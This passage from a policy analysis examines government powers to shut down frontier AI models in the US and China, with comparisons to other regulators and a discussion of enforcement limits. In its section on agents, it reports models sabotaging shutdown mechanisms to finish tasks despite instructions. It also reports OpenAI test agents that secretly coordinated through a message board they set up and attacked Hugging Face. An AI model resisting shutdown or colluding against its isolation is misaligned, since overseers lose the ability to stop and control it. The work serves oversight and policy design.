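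A company that suspects retaliation would have a stronger complaint. The FRONTIER Act lets it go straight to court to argue that the Act itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. This right may not cover a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish a critic, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. Congress could fix this by letting companies take any constitutional claim straight to court.

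The company would have less chance of getting compensation. The government must pay for property that it takes for public use, but usually not for stopping a dangerous activity. During the Second World War, it ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. If officials switched off an AI developer's model for a few weeks, the developer would face the same argument. It would have a much stronger case if the government used the model itself or kept a copy of the weights.

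Customers would have an even weaker claim, since they own neither the model nor the servers. Congress could still compensate companies for mistaken orders. This would be fair to the companies and would give officials a financial reason to be careful, though it might also make officials slow to act in a real emergency.

### How other industries stop dangerous products

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors already have emergency powers, and can use them with some confidence because they know what a safe product looks like and have people who can inspect it.

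On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. It approved a detailed inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines began flying the planes again within days. It was clear which aircraft the order covered and what mechanics had to check.

Aviation law also has a useful model for appeals. When the agency suspends a certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and gets an answer within five days. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, decides the challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act would set the same two deadlines, but the department would review its own order.

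Medicines regulators rely more on cooperation. The US Food and Drug Administration has no general power to order recalls of medicines, and companies usually recall them voluntarily. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that is an "imminent hazard". This has apparently happened only once, in 1977, after doctors linked the diabetes drug phenformin to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A drug company has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs the agency's approval for its next product.

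The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating plant, and each reactor's licence requires the operator to shut the reactor down if it exceeds set limits. In March 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989. The staff had clearly broken the rules, so the inspectors did not need to predict an accident.

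AI has no equivalent standards yet. The Bureau of AI notes that an "emergency" and a "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement rather than measurement. The FRONTIER Act would go further than the other American proposals towards solving this by licensing private verifiers to assess the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. These verifiers would need years to gain the experience that aviation inspectors have, so the first emergency orders would rest on much less settled evidence.

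### Free speech and public safety

A government that shuts down a chatbot cuts off a source of information that many people use every day. Londoño warns that unclear powers over AI companies put constitutionally protected expression at risk. An administration could, for example, suspend a model shortly before an election because officials disliked its answers, but claim that the reason was a secret security threat. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers, but they are suspicious of officials who block speech in advance. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to block a film had to go to court quickly and prove the case there.

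The safety argument is that companies should not have the final say when a mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Lieu says in *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. A coalition of consumer and AI-safety groups also wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. In its September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), the coalition says that companies have not been fully open about models escaping control. If that is right, a judge relying only on the company's account would often learn of the danger too late.

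The June order strengthens both arguments, because officials stopped two models without a suitable law and without giving reasons. A narrow statute could therefore protect companies better than none. It should let officials act first, but require them to defend the order before a judge within about a week and publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can. The FRONTIER Act falls short on both points, because a provisional order can avoid most court review for 45 days and the secretary does not have to publish it.

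To keep officials from bypassing it, the Act would make its emergency section the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter relied on possible use by foreign military intelligence, so he could have tried to send it even if the Act had been law. To close the gap, Congress would have to apply the same safeguards to every order that takes a model out of service on security grounds.

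## How China directs its AI companies

Chinese officials use the same kinds of methods as American officials to direct AI companies, but Chinese companies rarely challenge them in court. A company can sue a government agency, but the Communist Party directs the courts, and some decisions are final by law, including those from security reviews of foreign investment. A developer that receives an informal request therefore has to assume that officials could enforce it. Unlike the United States, China also requires a check before release, though regulators use it mainly to control what chatbots say.

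### Approval before release

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the basic rules. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services sold through an API. They exempt companies and institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. Unlike California's law, they therefore don't cover a developer's internal use of an unreleased model.

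A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice this takes in almost every public chatbot. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes two parallel filings. The older one, for algorithms, is largely a formality. The newer one, for generative models, is much harder:

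1. The developer tests its own model and submits the results, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
2. It gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts with which to test the model.
3. If officials dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again.
4. Once officials are satisfied, the Cyberspace Administration adds the service to its published list.

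*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the double filing still applies. An app that merely calls a filed model needs only a local registration.

The algorithm filing can take 40 working days, according to *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a commercial guide by AppInChina. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the model filing takes two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That average is twice the maximum early-access period under Trump's voluntary framework.

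By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on filed generative AI services (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025. Regulators therefore approved about 50 services a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025.

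### What the tests cover

A national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), tells developers how to test. It lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The others include discrimination, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy. The developer needs:

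- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers free of them
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture
- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week

The questions that a model should answer stop a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

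The standard is a recommendation, but Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that provincial offices often ask for better scores than it requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. The rules on training data may be easier to evade, since a company can hide from regulators what data it used.

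A model can pass these tests and still be dangerous. A technical document of February 2024 told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but the list of 31 risks includes none of these. Chinese regulators have the access to unreleased models that American testers must negotiate for, but the standard directs them to look for other risks.

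No model formally fails. Bit Wise reports that a developer whose model falls short tries again, sometimes for a long time, and that regulators publish only the successes. Angela Huyue Zhang considers this process closer to registration, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it closer to licensing, because officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better, since a public chatbot cannot lawfully operate without that acceptance.

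### Enforcement after launch

A Chinese provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep the records and notify the authorities. Canada's bill does not include this duty to report users. Chinese providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can warn it, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

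Much of this work is routine policing. In the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI that began in April 2026, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to a Xinhuanet report (2026). They targeted failure to file a model, among other violations. Huawei began checking for filings in its app store, which lets officials keep an unapproved service away from many users without visiting its developer. The report doesn't break down the penalties, so most of the cases may have been minor.

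Large companies usually get milder treatment. In April 2026 regulators punished the video app Jianying and two other services for failing to label AI-generated content properly (GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026)). They questioned the companies, ordered corrections and issued warnings. They also penalised the individuals responsible (Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026)).

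### Chips, passports and one-per-cent stakes

Chinese officials also give companies unpublished instructions. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The aim was to build up domestic suppliers, but the policy made developers' work harder. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips after officials encouraged it to, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training.

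China also restricts travel by individuals in the AI industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the officials feared they would reveal secrets. The American deemed-export rule is meant to prevent similar leaks.

The party and the state also have positions inside companies. The party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A stake that small earns little money, but a director sees the company's plans before the public does and can object early. The American government has a much larger stake in Intel, but it has no right to appoint a director there.

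### Ant, Didi and Manus

Before the AI boom, Chinese officials had already shown that they could halt a large technology company's plans at short notice. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, was about to raise more than $34 billion in the world's largest share sale. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start. The exchange cited changes in financial regulation. Regulators did have serious concerns about Ant's lending, but the suspension came so soon after Ma's criticism that other founders learned not to criticise regulators in public.

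The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly despite officials' advice to wait. Within days the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review, stopped Didi from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), nearly 5 per cent of its 2021 revenue. Didi publicly accepted the decision and regained permission to register users in January 2023.

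The third case concerns an AI company that had already left China. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025. The move helped it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), investigated the purchase and ordered Meta, on national-security grounds, to undo it.

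Meta complied with the order, though neither company was based in China. By June 2026 it had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus announced its return to independence in August, more than three months after the order (ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). It said it would delete some users' data from the months under Meta. The founders were back in charge by September, but it was still unclear who would own the company, and Tencent might become its largest shareholder (China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026)).

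Beijing probably succeeded because Manus's founders and Meta both had something to lose in China. The Financial Times reported in March that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the review. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, many times the price of Manus.

| Case | What officials stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020 | The share sale | Alipay and Ant's lending |
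| Didi, 2021 | New registrations and app downloads | Rides for people who already had the app |
| Manus, 2026 | The sale to Meta | The AI agent, except for some users' data |

In all three cases, officials blocked a deal or a company's growth and left the main service running. Didi had reported 377 million users in China over the year before its listing. A complete shutdown would have cut them off from the service and put millions of drivers out of work.

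### Subsidies and open models

The Chinese government also spends heavily on AI companies. Headlines in Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) mention a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) and 800 billion yuan of state-directed finance for AI, the digital economy and other priorities. Local governments add their own support. In Shanghai, companies can apply for three kinds of voucher, which help pay for rented computing power, other companies' models, and training data (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2026). The provider must be unrelated to the applicant, presumably so that companies can't claim for paying themselves.

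China also uses some subsidies to steer companies. The Financial Times reported that in late 2025 several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. These discounts may work better than an instruction to avoid Nvidia, because they offset some of the cost of the extra electricity that the less efficient Chinese chips use.

Local officials compete for AI companies, which affects how they regulate them. Beijing's cyberspace office gives developers individual guidance on filing, and the municipal government advertises in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city had about 30 per cent of the country's registered models. Because the office contributes to this ranking, it has a reason to get models approved, even while it checks them for forbidden content.

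The state has also tolerated the publication of model weights. The 2023 rules regulate services offered to the mainland public, so a laboratory that only publishes weights may not need to file. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that developers have promoted open models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. Open release also wins foreign users for Chinese technology. Officials could still restrict open release, and in the 2026 campaign they took down nine open datasets that broke the rules.

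### New rules in late 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the government would speed up work on one and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The statement gave no date for a draft. The government had promised much the same in July, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

Zhou (2026), writing for National Business Daily, gives the fullest account of that statement, much of which was meant to reassure companies. Wang promised predictable requirements, transition periods and sandboxes with more room for error. The government would encourage developers to disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities, which falls short of a legal duty. At the same event, another official predicted that the output of emerging industries would double to more than 10 trillion yuan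 (about $1.4 trillion) by the end of the decade.

China has a general duty to report cyber incidents. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report serious incidents, far less time than California gives frontier developers. The rules were written for breaches and outages, so they might not cover a model that deceived its developer without disrupting a network. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a clause on AI safety and development (Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2025)).

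Official language about extreme risks has become much stronger. A new government safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). In mid-November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and notes that the essay does not call for slowing down. The essay is good evidence that senior people may now discuss the danger openly, but weak evidence that officials are ready to stop a model because of it.

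### Could China switch its companies off?

The Chinese government can shut down a chatbot used in mainland China almost at will. Officials can suspend the service, remove its app and detain or fine the company's managers, probably within a day. The company has little hope of protection from a court.

Whether they would is less certain, because the agencies want different things. Seven of them issued the 2023 rules, and Bit Wise notes that the final version was more lenient than the first draft. The Cyberspace Administration is responsible for chatbot output, while the NDRC is responsible for economic growth and local governments have invested in the companies. In March 2025, for example, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the developer Zhipu, so closing it would cost each city money. A decision by the top leadership would override their objections, but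 someone would first have to persuade the leadership to make it.

Officials also have less control abroad. They can order a Chinese developer to close its overseas API, and the Manus case shows that they can pressure founders who have moved away. But they cannot order an American or European hosting company to stop running a Chinese model whose weights it has already downloaded. By tolerating open release, China has therefore weakened its own shutdown power, and each new open model weakens it further.

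No Chinese order to take a leading model out of service on safety grounds appears to be public. The United States gave such an order in June 2026, even though companies there can sue and often win. Little can be inferred from this about what Beijing would do in an emergency, but legal power has not been the main constraint in either country. Chinese officials would also have to recognise the emergency, and they would learn more from their filing tests about a model's views on history than about its ability to break into a power grid.

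## What a shutdown order can and cannot stop

How much a shutdown order achieves depends on who has the model when the order arrives. In June 2026 Anthropic controlled access to every copy of Fable 5 that the public could use, so one letter was enough to end public access. An order would be harder to enforce earlier in a model's life, when outsiders cannot see what the company does with it, and much harder later if the weights have spread.

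### From training run to published weights

The table follows a model through its life. The speeds are estimates, apart from the one for API access, which the June order tested.

| Stage | What has to stop | Who can stop it | Speed | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The job, and any restart from saved copies | Developer or data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Power use, job records, inspectors |
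| Internal use | Staff accounts, automated agents, further training | Developer | Hours to days | Access records, inspectors, whistleblowers |
| API access | Customers' requests | Developer | Hours | Send a prompt and see whether it fails |
| Cloud partners | The same model on other companies' platforms | Developer and each cloud company | Hours to days | Prompts on every platform |
| Customers' machines | Copies that customers run themselves | Each customer | Days to weeks | Inspection, or the customer's word |
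| Published weights | Downloads and hosted copies | Each hosting site | Never complete | Nobody can count private copies |

Stopping a training run is technically routine. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, most of them unplanned. After an interruption, engineers restart training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished weights. Checkpoints also make a halt easy to undo, so a shutdown order has to cover them and bar the company from moving them to another data centre.

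Ending public access does not end use inside the company. After the June letter, Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using both models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested internally, so cutting off the public would not have stopped them. An order aimed at that kind of danger has to end employees' access, halt automated agents and forbid further training from the same weights. Without the ban on training, the company could keep using a slightly altered model under a new name. The company should keep one sealed copy of the original model because investigators may need it.

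Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said officials had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not meet that deadline.

Customers could also reach the models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model through a managed service or secondary platform. The large cloud companies have only partial off-switches, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on models in use. Amazon's and OpenAI's published procedures mainly cover retiring an old model after giving customers notice. Google also has procedures for revoking access to designated models,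 including Mythos and Fable.

Some customers run a model on systems its developer cannot access. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, so an order to Anthropic alone would not have stopped military use. The government can instruct its own departments to stop using a model, but to stop a foreign customer it would need that customer's cooperation or a foreign court's help.

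Stolen or published weights are beyond recall. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first LLaMA model, and someone put the weights online within about a week. Meta's takedown requests removed some copies but could not remove them all. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits), about the size of a leading open model, in

8 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 8,000 seconds

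That is about 2 hours 13 minutes, less than half the time between the June letter and the loss of public access.

### Agents that keep running

A chatbot can do no more harm once it stops answering, but an agent may have left programs running elsewhere. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes the model, which only produces text, from the program that carries out the instructions in that text. That program is ordinary software, so whoever controls it can revoke its passwords, close its accounts or cut its connections, whatever text the model produces.

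Telling the model to stop is less reliable. Perez describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. To finish their task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which normally takes priority over what a user types, made most models more likely to resist. The scenarios were artificial, though, and the rate was about 16 per cent in a benchmark of more realistic situations.

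Officials may also not know which company to send a shutdown order to. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents set up a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, the government could not have known to send the order to OpenAI.

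*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off-switch works best as part of a plan that specifies what to stop, who can authorise it and which functions must continue by other means. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance instruments and found binding duties about stopping a system in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume.

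### Who lost access in June 2026

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to "hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number who could use Fable 5 rather than the number who relied on it, since the model was three days old. Mythos 5 had far fewer users. Anthropic's programme for cyber-defenders had roughly 50 partner organisations in the spring and was due to grow. Nobody seems to have published a total for lost work or revenue, so the evidence of disruption comes from individual cases.

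Software developers were the most visible group affected. The Next Web reported that those testing Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, a significant downgrade for heavy coding work. The web-hosting company Netlify warned customers on 13 June that requests to Fable 5 through its AI gateway were failing. It marked the incident resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), although the model was still offline.

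Security teams lost a tool that some were using to find flaws before attackers did. According to Steptoe, the open letter organised by Stamos complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". But BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that experts had been telling operators of industrial systems that they could improve their security without Mythos.

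Most customers probably had a tolerable substitute, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. The research firm Gartner warned businesses not to accept the automatic switch to an older Claude model without first deciding which tasks could safely use it. A hospital or bank might have tested its system only with the model that was no longer available.

There is little evidence that the order drove customers to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models the previous week on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all from Chinese companies. By mid-July the top five were, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But businesses had already been moving to these models because they were cheaper, and OpenRouter is only one marketplace.

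### What allied governments said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded on 14 June, shortly before the G7 summit in France, that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Canada depends heavily on a few American companies. RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026) estimates that three of them receive about 85 per cent of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure, and that another three account for about 88 per cent of businesses' use of general-purpose models.

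The European Commission's spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the order and called for faster investment in computing power (Renew Europe, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, 2026).

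The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that hosting an American service in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off. Independence would require European models as well as European data centres. The Decoder found that some European researchers wanted a large joint investment in such models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

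Canada and the EU had announced their main plans just before the shutdown. The Commission published its "tech sovereignty" package, with proposals on chips and cloud computing, on 3 June (DigiconAsia). Carney launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that includes a national supercomputer on 4 June, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The order therefore strengthened the case for existing policies, but it is unclear whether it changed what governments spent.

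### How soon a substitute appears

A shutdown keeps an ability out of reach only until someone else offers it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by comparing each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as well on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind and had just matched Fable 5.

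Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Even if American officials had never let Fable 5 return, foreigners would have had a model at least as good, by this measure, within 148 days of Fable 5's launch.

Other estimates of the gap in general ability are close to four months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can finish. The gap is longer for hacking, the ability that worried officials in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British testing institute AISI, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* suggests that the gap has not clearly narrowed further.

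A shutdown can delay wide access to an ability by roughly the time open models take to catch up, minus the time the model has already been public. If open models trail by six months and officials act four months after a release, even a permanent ban delays wide access by only about two months. The June order caused no delay for the behaviour in Amazon's report, because the open model Kimi K2.7 could already do the same thing.

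The substitutes are also cheaper and have weaker safeguards. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

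Hosting companies already run open models on a large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. American officials could try to order Fireworks, an American company, to stop hosting a particular model, but Fireworks' customers could move to a host abroad.

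### False locations and borrowed accounts

Users can evade a narrower order that blocks only some of them. The R Street Institute notes that a cheap virtual private network can disguise a user's location and that an American can forward a model's answers to anyone. Identity checks would not stop an American from forwarding answers or lending an account. In June, Anthropic closed these gaps only by blocking all users.

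### Control through chips and power

Governments could stop more AI activity by controlling the hardware that models run on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated how ready the necessary tools were. A rating of "high" means that no technical obstacle remains, even if no government has the tool in place.

| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
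| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips | High |
| Gathering AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that securely report their location | Low |
| Chips that monitor or restrict their own use | Low |

A location check could work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than

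200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away

An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The hardware has to resist tampering, because an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could defeat the method by answering from another machine. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless its digital licence is regularly renewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such mechanisms may be difficult to secure against a determined owner.

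Cutting the power is much simpler. Inspectors could confirm it from the electricity supply, or perhaps with thermal cameras, if they also accounted for backup generators. Power readings are good evidence that a large training run has stopped, but they could easily miss someone still using a finished model. A server with eight AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the 15 megawatts a halted data centre might still draw for cooling and other computing. Inspectors would need records or cameras inside the building to find that server.

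The limited reach of a shutdown order matters more as models spread, because running a model takes few chips. To enforce an order beyond its own companies, a government would need a reliable register of existing chips, a legal right to inspect data centres, tamper-resistant hardware and agreements with other countries, above all China. None of these exists in the form required. Export controls are a partial substitute, but they do not switch off chips buyers already have.

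### Rehearsing a shutdown

No developer or government appears to have published an account of a full rehearsal of taking a frontier model out of service. The closest evidence comes from electricity grids. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours while keeping its most important jobs running. A Texas law passed the same year requires utilities to be able to cut off large new users, including data centres, in a grid emergency.

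Disconnecting several large data centres too quickly can endanger the power grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power almost at once. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far. An order to disconnect several large sites should therefore give grid operators warning and require the sites to reduce their load in steps.

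A data centre may also run services that have nothing to do with AI. After a fire in September 2025 at a South Korean government data centre, officials had to suspend 647 public systems, some for weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips away from other important computing for this reason.

Customers have more guidance than developers do. Greenberg Traurig advises them to list every tool that could call a frontier model and to record when they stopped using it and what replaced it. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A bank could extend this by switching off its main AI model for a day each year and seeing what fails.

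### Useful time or lost customers

The case for a shutdown depends on closed models being more capable than open ones. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair software before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A shutdown may widen the gap, because developers abroad could no longer access the closed model to distil it. The French council thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly used distillation to catch up.

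The R Street Institute argues instead that the June order drew attention to the need for alternatives to American AI. This is a serious long-term drawback, though the evidence so far consists mostly of speeches and plans that predate the order. A second shutdown, or one lasting months, would probably drive away many more customers than the 18-day shutdown did.

A shutdown order can drive away many customers and still delay the few people it is meant to stop. A company that summarises contracts can switch to a cheaper model in a day, which costs American developers money but makes no one less safe. An attacker who needs the most capable model has no equally good alternative until open models catch up.

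The delay's usefulness depends on what defenders do with it, and the June order cut off their access to Mythos 5 too. Even the first organisations to get it back lost 14 days of a 4 to 7 month head start, or 7 to 12 per cent. A future order could exempt vetted defenders from the start.
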